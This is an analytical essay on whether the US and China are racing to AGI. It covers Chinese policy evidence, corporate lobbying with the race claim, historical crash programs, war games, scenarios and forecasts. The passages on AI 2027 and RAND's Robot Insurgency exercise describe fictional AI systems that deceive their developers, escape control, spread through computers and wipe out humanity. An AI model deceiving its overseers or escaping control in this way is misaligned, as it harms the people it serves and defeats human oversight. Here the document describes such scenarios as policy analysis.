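Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a general-purpose technology in many sectors, not to achieve AGI. In Transformer, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace similarly describes the Communist Party's approach as "very instrumental", meaning that the Party asks what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. On this reading, China mainly wants to spread the use of AI and become self-sufficient, and the United States is racing toward a goal that Chinese leaders don't share.

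The other reading is that Beijing is also pursuing AGI but says little about it. Supporters of this reading can cite the new mention of AGI in the five-year plan, the executives' statements and an institute in the capital devoted to AGI. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing considers AI unlike any other general-purpose technology, which makes the usual comparison with electricity less reassuring. A government that expected AGI to bring dominance would also have good reason not to announce its plans.

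For that reason, a public plan's omission of AGI is weak evidence that the government isn't pursuing it. Suppose the two readings are equally likely at first. A government interested only in diffusion might leave AGI out of "AI Plus" 90 percent of the time, and one quietly pursuing AGI might do so 70 percent of the time. The omission then raises the probability of the diffusion reading from 50 to only 56 percent.

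The government's use of chips is more informative, because a crash program would be hard to run without concentrating them. According to Transformer, China has made no concerted move to do this. If a government pursuing AGI would leave its chips dispersed 40 percent of the time, and one interested only in diffusion would do so 90 percent of the time, this evidence alone would raise the probability that China is interested only in diffusion from 50 to 69 percent. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why budgets and chips deserve more weight than slogans.

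The national computing network in the five-year plan is weak evidence of a crash program. Sending work to underused data centers helps many companies run models, but training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips working closely together. An order giving most of the country's best chips to one or two developers would be much stronger evidence.

Secrecy would be another sign that Beijing expects the first AGI to override all rivals. A government with that expectation wouldn't let its companies publish their best models, yet the State Council encourages open models. A government order to stop publishing would be stronger evidence than a company's own decision, because a company might close a model just to make money. Beijing has already told AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States, according to a Reuters report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025),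 but it could also have done so to protect ordinary trade secrets.

The evidence so far suggests that China mainly aims to spread the use of AI and become self-sufficient, while keeping AGI open as a research goal. But those aims can change faster than industrial capacity can. Several Chinese companies already have the staff and models to join a race to AGI, and if Chinese leaders decided the race was worth winning, they could redirect chips and money within months.

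### How the race claim took hold in Washington

American officials began to worry about losing an AI race soon after the 2017 plan appeared. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest with the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic. That same year, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

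Technology companies soon used the same argument against regulation. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018 about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. His prepared notes also included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

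The claim became more official in 2021 with the report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, chaired the commission, and many of its members came from the industry. The commission warned that the United States wasn't prepared to compete with China, and recommended more federal research money, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Several people from the commission or the same policy circles then helped design the Biden administration's chip controls of October 2022.

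At this stage the race was mainly about technological leadership. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, senior officials became more concerned about AGI, and three ideas spread together in Washington: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. By January 2025, Axios was reporting that President Biden's top officials had calculated every move on AI to keep China from getting ahead.

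*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) identifies a related theme in Congress's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI. It calls this theme "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies serve the country's values and interests by building AI. One witness warned lawmakers not to copy China's regulations. People who hold this belief can see a limit on an American company as a concession to China even if nobody is racing to AGI.

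Trump officials still spoke of a "race" but changed what it meant. According to Transformer, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the belief in near-term AGI harmful and "effectively proven wrong". When AGI seems far off, there is less reason to keep chips from China and more reason to sell American technology everywhere. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes national security experts' anger when the administration let sales of some Nvidia chips to China resume.

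By the spring of 2026, the argument had reached local disputes over data centers. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) describes an emerging theory that Chinese propaganda was partly responsible for Americans' opposition to the centers. It also cites a WIRED report that a group with funding from technology figures had paid influencers to portray China as a technological threat.

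### The study of corporate lobbying

The most detailed account of how companies used the race claim is a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, Coleman Snell and a fourth co-author, who described it in the May 2026 article before the paper came out. The article draws on newspaper advertisements, company submissions to the government, congressional testimony, campaign websites and political spending. Here are some of the policies it connects to the claim:

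| Company | Policy it wanted | Argument about China |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | More military spending on AI | China was spending three times as much as the United States |
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls | China could surpass the United States economically and militarily |
| Nvidia | Looser chip controls | America wins by sharing its technology with the world |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | Defeat of a California bill requiring safety tests, 2024 | The bill would let China take the lead |
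| OpenAI | Faster data center construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules, 2025 | More than 30 mentions of China in one submission |

The chip companies and AI developers in this table draw different conclusions from the race. At an event covered in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that selling certain chips to China was "mortgaging our future". Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips needed controls but also wanted to spread American technology abroad. Each position suited the executive's company, since AMD sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers that lack them. A government therefore can't choose a chip policy based on the race claim alone.

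The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, also found that the loudest supporters of the race claim came mainly from technology companies and the US defense establishment.

The study is good evidence that companies found the claim useful, but much weaker evidence that their lobbying changed policy. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Palantir and Scale AI, which had warned about China, won large contracts in those years. The Pentagon might have bought the same systems without the warnings. The study gives striking examples but doesn't count how often companies lobbied with and without mentioning China, so it can't show how much they relied on the argument.

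The article discloses that the main funder of its publisher, Transformer, also funded RAND and CSET, two of the organizations that the article says shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China. The funder is a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy.

### Whether the claim could still be true

A company can benefit from a claim that is true, as flood insurers do when they warn about floods. Scale AI would have wanted military contracts whether or not China was racing, so its warnings are weak evidence either way. The study gives policymakers a reason to discount what companies say about China, but only evidence from China can show whether the companies are right.

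The same caution applies to Chinese denials of a race. In April 2026 Xue Lan, a professor who advises China's State Council, told a panel in the US Capitol that the AI race was "an inaccurate narrative", according to the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group hostile to the event. He could be right, but China would benefit if Americans believed him and relaxed their chip controls.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's own argument goes further than the lobbying study. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he calls the idea of a US-Chinese race for global dominance largely a fiction, because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He thinks the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

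He is probably right that there is no race for lasting dominance through AGI, since China's plans and its use of chips show little sign of one. But the 2017 plan alone shows that China wants to lead the world in AI, and its companies compete directly with American ones. An American official who says the two countries are competing for technological leadership is therefore correct, but that competition doesn't prove that China is rushing to build AGI.

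That mistake could eventually make the claim true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to race if the idea takes hold, even if it isn't racing now. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, saw a small example at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

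## What past crash programs and arms races show

The United States has twice rushed to build weapons after overestimating a rival. It started its atomic bomb project out of fear of a German bomb that was far from complete, and its missile build-up of the 1960s followed a false estimate of the Soviet arsenal. The atomic bomb project succeeded within three years, so people who want a national effort to build AGI often cite it, along with the Moon landing. People who doubt that being first matters tend to cite electricity and computers, which took decades to spread.

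AI differs from most of these precedents in that private companies own the technology and earn money from it, rivals can copy it as software, and nobody has agreed on a test of success.

| Case | Owner of the results | Commercial revenue | What a rival needed to match it | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (atomic bomb, 1942–1946) | US government | None | A design, uranium and huge factories | A nuclear explosion |
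| Missile race (from 1957) | The two governments | Military contracts only | Missile factories and launch sites | None; officials compared numbers |
| Apollo (Moon landing, 1961–1972) | US government | Government contracts only | A giant rocket | Landing on the Moon and returning safely |
| Spread of computers (United States and Japan, 1980s and 1990s) | Private companies | Large | Computers and trained people | Productivity growth, visible years later |
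| SEMATECH (chipmaking, from 1987) | Member companies | Large | Better equipment and factory methods | Making advanced chips with only US equipment |
| Exascale Computing Project (2016–2024) | US government; much of the software is free to all | Small | Fast chips and rewritten programs | Speed targets set in advance |
| AI | Mostly private companies | Large | A copy of the model and chips to run it | None agreed |

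### The Manhattan Project

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission eight months earlier. The US Army took over the American effort in 1942 and tested the first bomb on July 16, 1945.

The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and had spent $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work*. That is roughly $30 billion to $50 billion today, by the conversion in Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives an average of $5 billion in 1996 prices for each of the first four bombs, which together cost about 0.6 percent of what the United States spent on the war. The project was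 cheap as insurance against a German bomb. A similar AI project wouldn't need the government to raise money on this scale, because American private investment in AI in 2025 alone was at least five times the Manhattan Project's cost in today's dollars.

More than half of the money went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where two plants used different methods to separate the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs. Each cost about half a billion dollars. Reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium as an alternative. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, received only about 4 percent of the money. The army saved time by paying for several methods before anyone knew which would work. American AI developers already pursue several methods without a government plan, though they also repeat one another's work.

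Private companies also did much of the wartime work. DuPont built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the government owned the plant and the plutonium. AI developers own their models and have investors who expect a return, so a government that wanted the same control would have to buy it or take it by law.

Most Manhattan Project workers didn't know what they were making, but this secrecy didn't stop Soviet spies. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. The Soviet Union didn't test it until August 29, 1949, four years after the American test, because it also had to find uranium and build reactors. A stolen AI model would work as soon as the thief ran it on suitable chips, so a lead in AI would probably be shorter than the four-year American monopoly on the bomb.

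Germany decided in 1942 not to mount an industrial-scale effort to build an atomic bomb. Allied investigators found evidence of this in late 1944, but the American project continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos because of the news. By then the project had other purposes, above all ending the war with Japan. An AGI program started out of fear of China could also outlast that fear, especially once agencies and investors depended on it.

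The American atomic monopoly didn't bring lasting dominance. The Soviet Union rejected a US proposal for international control of atomic energy in 1946 and blockaded West Berlin in 1948, though it had no atomic bombs. This history counts against the idea that the first country with a decisive weapon can automatically dictate terms. But early bombs were scarce (the United States had only about a dozen in 1947) and couldn't help design better ones, whereas the case for dominance through AGI depends on a technology that improves itself.

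### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence officers thought the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, satellite photographs had persuaded intelligence officers that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had, and the true number was probably four.

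The mistake came partly from treating what Soviet factories could build as a forecast of what they would build. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this mistake by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, made some of the highest estimates. The same mistake is possible with China, whose companies could join a race to AGI but show few signs of a crash program.

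The United States kept building missiles after the estimate was corrected, and by 1967 it had more than 1,000 intercontinental ones. Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for the American advantage. The Soviet Union overtook the United States in intercontinental missiles around 1970. Soviet generals might have wanted a large arsenal anyway, but the American build-up gave them a strong argument for one.

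CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) similarly argues that the perception of an AI race is more dangerous than falling behind, because it could lead every country to deploy unsafe systems. The missile gap supports the part about perception, but intelligence agencies can also underestimate a rival. In July 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet atomic test would most likely come in mid-1953. It came the next month.

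American officials know more about China's released models than their predecessors knew about Soviet missiles, because anyone can test those models, but they know much less about the unreleased ones.

### Apollo

In May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely by the end of the decade. The goal favored the United States because both countries would need a far larger rocket than they had, which made the Soviet head start less of an advantage. No government can choose a finish line for AGI this way, because its rivals needn't accept its definition.

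Apollo cost about $25 billion and employed some 400,000 people at its peak, most of them at private contractors. It also shows that a leader can sometimes pause without losing the race. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts. NASA redesigned the capsule and flew no crew for more than 20 months, yet it landed two men on the Moon in July 1969. The Soviet program had its own fatal accident in 1967, and its Moon rocket failed in every test. A 20-month American pause in AI would be much riskier if China continued, because it would last far longer than the current American lead.

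The Soviet government didn't formally commit to landing a cosmonaut on the Moon until 1964, three years after Kennedy's speech. It might have tried eventually without an American program, but the timing is consistent with the worry that announcing a race can bring a rival into it.

The Moon landing ended the race but did not give the United States control of space. NASA canceled the last three planned landings, and nobody has walked on the Moon since December 1972. NASA's share of federal spending fell from more than 4 percent in 1966 to about 1 percent in 1975. The Soviet Union turned to space stations and launched the first one in 1971. The United States could win the Moon race because the prize was prestige and the whole world could see who had earned it. AI developers, by contrast, would have no reason to stop after someone announced AGI, since their customers would still pay for better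 models.

### Ding's theory of diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that political leaders pay too much attention to who invents a technology and too little to who spreads it. His 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other technologies more valuable. Ding finds that the greatest gains went to countries that trained enough ordinary engineers to use a new technology everywhere, whereas an older theory holds that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few fast-growing industries. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany had the leading chemists, but American productivity surged as machine tools spread through many industries.

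Ding's case from the computer age is a useful test because the older theory predicts the wrong result. In the 1980s Japanese companies led the world in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economic power. But computers spread faster and more widely in the American economy, including in services, which employ most people. Ding attributes this to the larger number of Americans with computing skills, many of them from new university courses in computer science. The benefits were still missing from the productivity statistics in 1987, as the economist Robert Solow remarked, but American productivity growth accelerated in the 1990s while Japan fell behind.

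In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) debate these findings with Ding. David Kang, one of the contributors, thinks Japan simply had too few people to overtake the United States. Ding answers that in the early 1990s Japan reached about 85 percent of American output per person and 71 percent of total American output. Those figures can't use the same prices, because Japan had about half as many people, so 85 percent per person would put its total at only about 43 percent. The higher total probably reflects the strong yen of the time.

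Kang's objection is therefore serious. To match the American economy, Japan would have needed about twice the American output per person, whereas China, with four times as many people as the United States, needs only a quarter of it. Japan's property and stock markets also crashed in the early 1990s, which makes the effect of computers harder to isolate. Japan's case is good evidence that leading in a few advanced industries isn't enough, but weaker evidence that slow diffusion would hold China back.

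Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise the main objection to applying the theory to AGI. They ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. Ding's mechanism depends on people learning new skills, and AGI might supply those skills itself. A factory that now waits for scarce engineers to connect its machines could instead use as many copies of the AI as it could afford, so the first country to build AGI might also be the first to spread it. But skills are only one cause of delay, and regulation, distrust and old equipment could still slow adoption.

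Daniel Drezner objects on more practical grounds that the theory can identify a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, and that the technology's benefits arrive too late to interest politicians. Ding replies that researchers can look for early signs by counting how many fields use a technology's vocabulary in their patents. He also thinks leaders can use the theory to see what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to the supply of AI engineers. He considers the United States better placed than China on the supply of such skills, despite the low U.S. ranking for AI adoption.

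Armies also have to learn how to use what others have invented. CSET's essay on national power after AI gives the example of Germany's Blitzkrieg, a new way of fighting with motor vehicles and radios that other armies also had. None of this history includes a machine that could do the learning itself. Ding's evidence is therefore strong for AI that spreads as computers did, but has little bearing on a rapid takeoff from AGI.

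### SEMATECH

Japan's success in chips also led to one of the best-known American partnerships between government and industry. Japan passed the United States in semiconductor production in 1985, according to *Federal Research* (1992), a review by GAO, Congress's auditing agency. Factory methods were a large part of the problem. According to the National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003), Japanese plants processed two to three times as many wafers, the silicon discs that hold the chips, as American plants did in the same time with the same equipment.

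American chipmakers founded SEMATECH in 1987 to improve their manufacturing together. The Defense Department contributed $100 million a year, and the member companies, 14 of them in 1989, paid at least half of the budget. Federal support lasted longer than the planned five years. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, put total government investment at about $850 million.

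SEMATECH's member companies ran the program. Congress limited the Pentagon's power to change the research, and the Pentagon's representative on the board had no vote, according to CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act*. About 220 of the 650 to 700 staff were on loan from member companies and took the results back to them. In 1989 SEMATECH signed a $110 million research agreement with Sandia National Laboratories, whose scientists helped small equipment makers design and test more reliable tools. Sandia supplied expertise that those equipment makers lacked, but it didn't compete with the chipmakers or direct their work.

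SEMATECH at first planned to spend more than 80 percent of its budget internally, mainly on a factory for testing advanced production methods. In 1989 it found that its members expected to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. It then moved money to those suppliers, and by 1991 it was spending about 48 percent of its budget on outside research. One supplier, GCA, which made machines for printing circuits on wafers, closed even though SEMATECH had invested $75 million in it.

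The consortium's final report, *SEMATECH 1987–1997*, claims that American industry had regained world leadership in chip manufacturing by 1992. GAO expected only parity in equipment that year and noted that Japanese companies still had lower costs because more of their chips worked. American companies regained the largest share of world chip sales soon afterward, but trade agreements with Japan, new Korean competitors and demand for Intel's processors also helped. SEMATECH probably contributed to the recovery, but nobody can say how much.

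GAO also criticized the government for having no rule on when to stop funding. SEMATECH's board voted in July 1994 to continue without federal money, which is unusual for a subsidized program.

AI resembles the SEMATECH case more than the Manhattan Project, because private companies own the technology and sell it in competition with foreign rivals. The main difference is what the companies can share. Chipmakers could cooperate on factory equipment and still compete on chip designs, but an AI developer's training methods are among its most valuable secrets. AI developers could more easily work together on protection against theft and methods for testing dangerous abilities, since every developer needs them and few customers choose a model because of them. Even then, companies outside the group might object. According to *The Tunnel at the End of the Light* in *Issues in Science and Technology*,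 critics of SEMATECH complained that it favored the mass-market chips its members made, and that work half funded by taxpayers should be equally available to everyone.

### The Exascale Computing Project

More recently, the national laboratories led the Exascale Computing Project, a partnership to prepare for exascale computers, which can do at least a billion billion calculations a second. The project began in 2016 with a budget of $1.8 billion and involved 15 laboratories and about 1,000 people, according to *DOE Exascale Computing Project*, by its director, Diachin (2023). Laboratory scientists and their university and industrial partners wrote programs for subjects such as fusion, earthquakes and nuclear weapons, along with the shared software those programs rely on. The Energy Department bought the computers separately.

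Companies designed the hardware. The department paid six of them, including Intel, AMD and Nvidia, more than $280 million for research on faster chips and networks, and the companies covered 40 to 50 percent of the total cost. Funding several companies turned out to be useful, because Intel's delays held up Argonne's Aurora computer, but Oak Ridge's Frontier, which used AMD chips, passed the exascale mark in 2022. The same approach would give the government much less influence over AI hardware, because $280 million is about a thousandth of American private investment in AI in 2025.

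Unlike an AGI program, the project had measurable goals. At least six of 11 selected software programs had to perform 50 times better than at the start, and outside experts checked the results. In a final presentation under the same title, Diachin (2024) reported that nine had met this goal, and a tenth followed. The target was less demanding than it sounds, since Frontier was almost 70 times as fast as Oak Ridge's main computer of 2016. Still, software doesn't speed up automatically on new hardware, and rewriting the programs for thousands of graphics chips took years.

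The race to build an exascale supercomputer had a clear test, but the test didn't settle which country won. Frontier was the first exascale machine on the public ranking of supercomputers, but according to 2021 reports, China had already built two and chosen not to enter them. If a country reached AGI in secret, its rivals could be just as unsure who had won.

The project's fixed goals also made it slow to respond to AI. Doug Kothe, a former director who is now Sandia's chief research officer, discusses its lessons in a talk for Sandia, *Exascale Computing Project* (2025). He estimates that less than 5 percent of the money went to AI, which would be under $90 million. It took six months to persuade the project's sponsors to start any formal AI work, which began with $500,000 for each of eight laboratories. Kothe thinks that formal goals helped the teams stay focused and finish, but that unnecessary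 rules added perhaps 10 percent to the cost and time. He also says people treated the 2016 mission statement as if it could not be changed. When the project ended, ChatGPT had been on the market for more than a year, and the laboratories had no formal program to succeed the project.

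## War games, scenarios, forecasts and opinion surveys

No past program built a machine that could improve itself, so there is no precedent for how governments would behave when AGI is close. Researchers have instead asked people to act out a race, describe one, predict who will lead it or say what they want from it. The answers are judgments about events that haven't happened. They can expose disagreements and oversights, but asking more people won't correct a mistaken assumption that they all share.

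### War games

| Exercise | Runs | Players' roles | Situation | How a run ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | The US and Chinese governments and two technology companies | Years of competition to build very advanced AI | Usually a roll of the dice on whether the AI is safe |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Advisers to the US president | China starts a crash program for AGI, then an American company claims to have it | Advice to the president |
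| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Advisers to the US president | A huge cyberattack turns out to come from uncontrolled AI | Advice to the president |

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first developed the game Intelligence Rising in 2018. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) review the 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 included people who worked in AI or were training to. In the briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, Intelligence Rising's organizers ask players to act as the United States, China, Alphabet (Google's parent company) or Tencent might.

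Each turn covers two years. Each team chooses two policies, which can be anything from a treaty to a cyberattack, and divides its research effort among AI technologies. Teams commit to their moves without seeing the other teams' moves, and they can keep their choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. The most advanced technology in the game is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, a category that includes AGI.

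No team delayed deploying such a system because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Players running companies told governments that safety was important, then put most of their research into getting ahead. Several teams often finished on the same final turn, each with its own system, and one unsafe system was enough for a bad ending. For example, if three teams each had an independent 80 percent chance of deploying a safe system, all three would be safe only 51 percent of the time.

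In "quite a few" games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. These were often cyberattacks, but players used nuclear weapons in a few games. In about a third of the most recent games, the contest for compute led China to seize Taiwan's chip factories, which slowed AI development but didn't stop it.

Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to build the technology jointly. When they did, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a large research program cheated. Games went better when governments coordinated or paused development before reaching AGI. When they paused, teams had less to gain by continuing than they would have had later, when deciding whether to deploy.

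Players also had to decide how much control governments should take over AI companies. The Chinese government and its company usually acted as one team, and outright nationalization was common late in the game. American players more often formed partnerships in which the company kept the final say over deployment. The rules encouraged this difference by requiring American attempts at nationalization to overcome opposition from Congress or the courts.

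These results can't be used to estimate the odds of each outcome, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't count how many games ended in war, cooperation or disaster, and they had written records of only 17 of the 43. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it and helped write the paper. They also built in the assumption that companies would outpace governments unless governments acted early, so the finding that governments reacted too slowly comes partly from the rules. Players portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, but this is evidence of how mostly Western players imagine Chinese leaders, since 21 of the games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China.

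The players' refusal to delay deployment is more informative, because the rules let them choose and many knew the risks. Even so, players who gamble on the last turn don't have to live with the outcome, as real leaders would.

Running the games made the facilitators more worried that a country about to lose the race would start a war. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. Such an agreement would reduce the loser's reason to attack, but the facilitators admit they don't know how anyone could stop the winner from breaking it.

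RAND's exercises are shorter and have a narrower aim, to find out what the US government would need in a crisis. Groups of 10 to 16 people meet for two hours without preparation and play the president's senior national security advisers. Rich Girven of RAND says that it had run 52 sessions using nine crisis scenarios by late 2025, and that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness".

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the crisis that most resembles a race to AGI. Players learned from US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. That is about 16 times China's private investment in AI in 2025. In the second turn, a leading American company asked for government support because it had passed a threshold that it considered AGI.

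Players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulations, and looked for ways to give AI developers access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about how to treat China, and the split followed their beliefs about whether the first country to reach AGI would keep a decisive strategic advantage. Players who expected a lasting advantage wanted aggressive measures, taken faster than normal government procedures allow. Those more worried about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. The exercise gave players no way to find out who was right about the advantage. They wanted the government to be able to check quickly whether a claim to have built AGI was true and whether being first would matter for long.

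No one played China in these sessions, and each run ended with advice, so they can't show how often a race leads to war. They also began by presenting a Chinese crash program as fact. Real intelligence would probably be more ambiguous, and there is little public evidence of such a program so far.

In the Robot Insurgency exercise, players faced a massive cyberattack without knowing who was responsible. About a week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had launched it and were spreading through the world's computers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, and that many thought the government had no adequate plan for any of these cases. The exercise is not evidence of how likely such an attack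 is, because its designers wrote the loss of control into the story. But it suggests one way a race could make an accident worse, because a government that expects an attack from its rival could retaliate against the wrong party.

### RAND's scenarios and AI 2027

A scenario is a written account of a possible future. Its writers choose every event, so it can show that a set of assumptions are consistent with each other but not that the events are likely.

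*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a 2025 RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight futures that differ partly in how centralized AGI development is. A summary on the website geopolitic.ro (2025) describes three of them. In "The New '90s", centralized development strengthens the United States and others trail behind, as they did after the Cold War. In "Cold War 2", development is decentralized and America's rivals, especially China, gain. In "The Corked Bottle", several actors work on AGI until a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to halt its development.

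The contrast between the first two is plausible because a technology that few groups have is harder to copy. But centralization helps the United States only if the centralized project is American and secure. A single project would give spies one target, and theft of models or algorithms was one of the most common events in Intelligence Rising. If China stole the work of a centralized American project, the United States could accept the drawbacks of centralization and still end up in something like "Cold War 2".

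*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, tells one story in much more detail. China gathers its best AI researchers and chips into a national project, then steals a leading model from a fictional American company in early 2027. AI soon does most of the American company's research. Later that year the company's staff find signs that its newest system is deceiving them, while the Chinese project is only a few months behind. The story then splits into two endings.

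In the "race" ending, American leaders keep using the suspect system because they fear losing their lead. The American and Chinese AIs arrange a false peace between the two countries and kill humanity in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the US government brings the leading companies' compute together in one project, and engineers rebuild the AI so they can follow its reasoning. The United States stays ahead and reaches a settlement with China, but a small group of Americans ends up with enormous power. The second ending depends on the lead lasting just long enough for the repairs, and the writers chose both durations.

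The writers graded their 2025 predictions in early 2026. They found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as in the story, while most of their less precise predictions were roughly on schedule. At that speed, the 33 months between the story's publication and the end of 2027 would take about 51, which would move the crisis to the middle of 2029. The grades are useful evidence about the pace of AI, but they don't test the political part of the story, because the theft, the choice between racing and slowing down, and the treaty all come after 2025.

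### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes a good and a bad outcome of the competition with China. In the good one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped most distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American models gain in 2028. Most of the world uses American AI, and the size of the lead makes China more willing to cooperate on safety. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to use faster than the United States does, sells cheap systems abroad and uses AI to strengthen its hackers and its domestic surveillance.

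Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. It competes with Chinese developers that charge much less, and it accuses them of copying its models. Tighter chip controls would weaken those competitors, rules against distillation would protect Anthropic's product, and government support for AI exports could bring it customers. The paper does acknowledge that "race" is a misleading word.

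In the bad scenario, the gap is close to the present one of roughly four to nine months, so the scenario is worse than the present mainly because of faster Chinese adoption. Stricter chip controls could slow that adoption, since running AI for millions of users also takes compute. They wouldn't speed up adoption in American hospitals or factories, although Anthropic also wants faster adoption in the United States.

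Jeffrey Ding, who studies how technologies spread, criticizes the paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI. He objects that it considers only two scenarios, and that Anthropic expects armed forces to use new AI abilities within weeks, whereas electricity took decades to change them. He also doubts that China would be better at adopting AI, because Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. Even AI that writes software requires people to reorganize their work. In one OpenAI experiment with a product written entirely by AI, three engineers spent every Friday for a time cleaning up the AI's poor work.

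This is a good reason to doubt the figure of weeks, but Ding only briefly mentions the main objection to his theory, that AI might speed up its own development and spread. He also questions whether a large American lead would be safer, but the result he cites from Armstrong and colleagues' race model is about adding more teams, not the size of the lead. In that model, when everyone's capability is known, a larger lead makes the winner more careful, which supports Anthropic's position.

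Anthropic also warns that close competition with Chinese developers discourages safety work, but neither scenario describes American companies using up a 24-month lead by racing one another.

### Forecasts of who will lead

Forecasts of which country will lead in AI often start with compute, because companies publish their plans for chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of such plans that projects Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow over that period if Nvidia's grew faster. Another study that Anthropic cites estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls.

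Converting a compute advantage into months of lead is much harder. Anthropic attributes China's short lag, despite its shortage of compute, to smuggled chips, rented foreign data centers and distillation, and thinks that closing these channels could produce a US lead of 12 to 24 months. If Chinese developers have kept up mainly through efficient methods or published research, closing the channels would widen the gap less. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on foreign data centers provides a partial test of Anthropic's explanation. If the lag stayed near its recent average of seven months after two years of strict enforcement, that would count against the explanation.

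A forecast of who leads in 2028 matters more if AGI arrives around then, but forecasts of the date have been unreliable, some too early and others too late. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. ChinAI points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans would arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ding has been hearing since 2017 that AGI is two years away. The designers of Intelligence Rising underestimated the pace of progress. In 2019 they made AI in the game advance faster than they expected, to unsettle the players, and the faster pace was closer to what happened.

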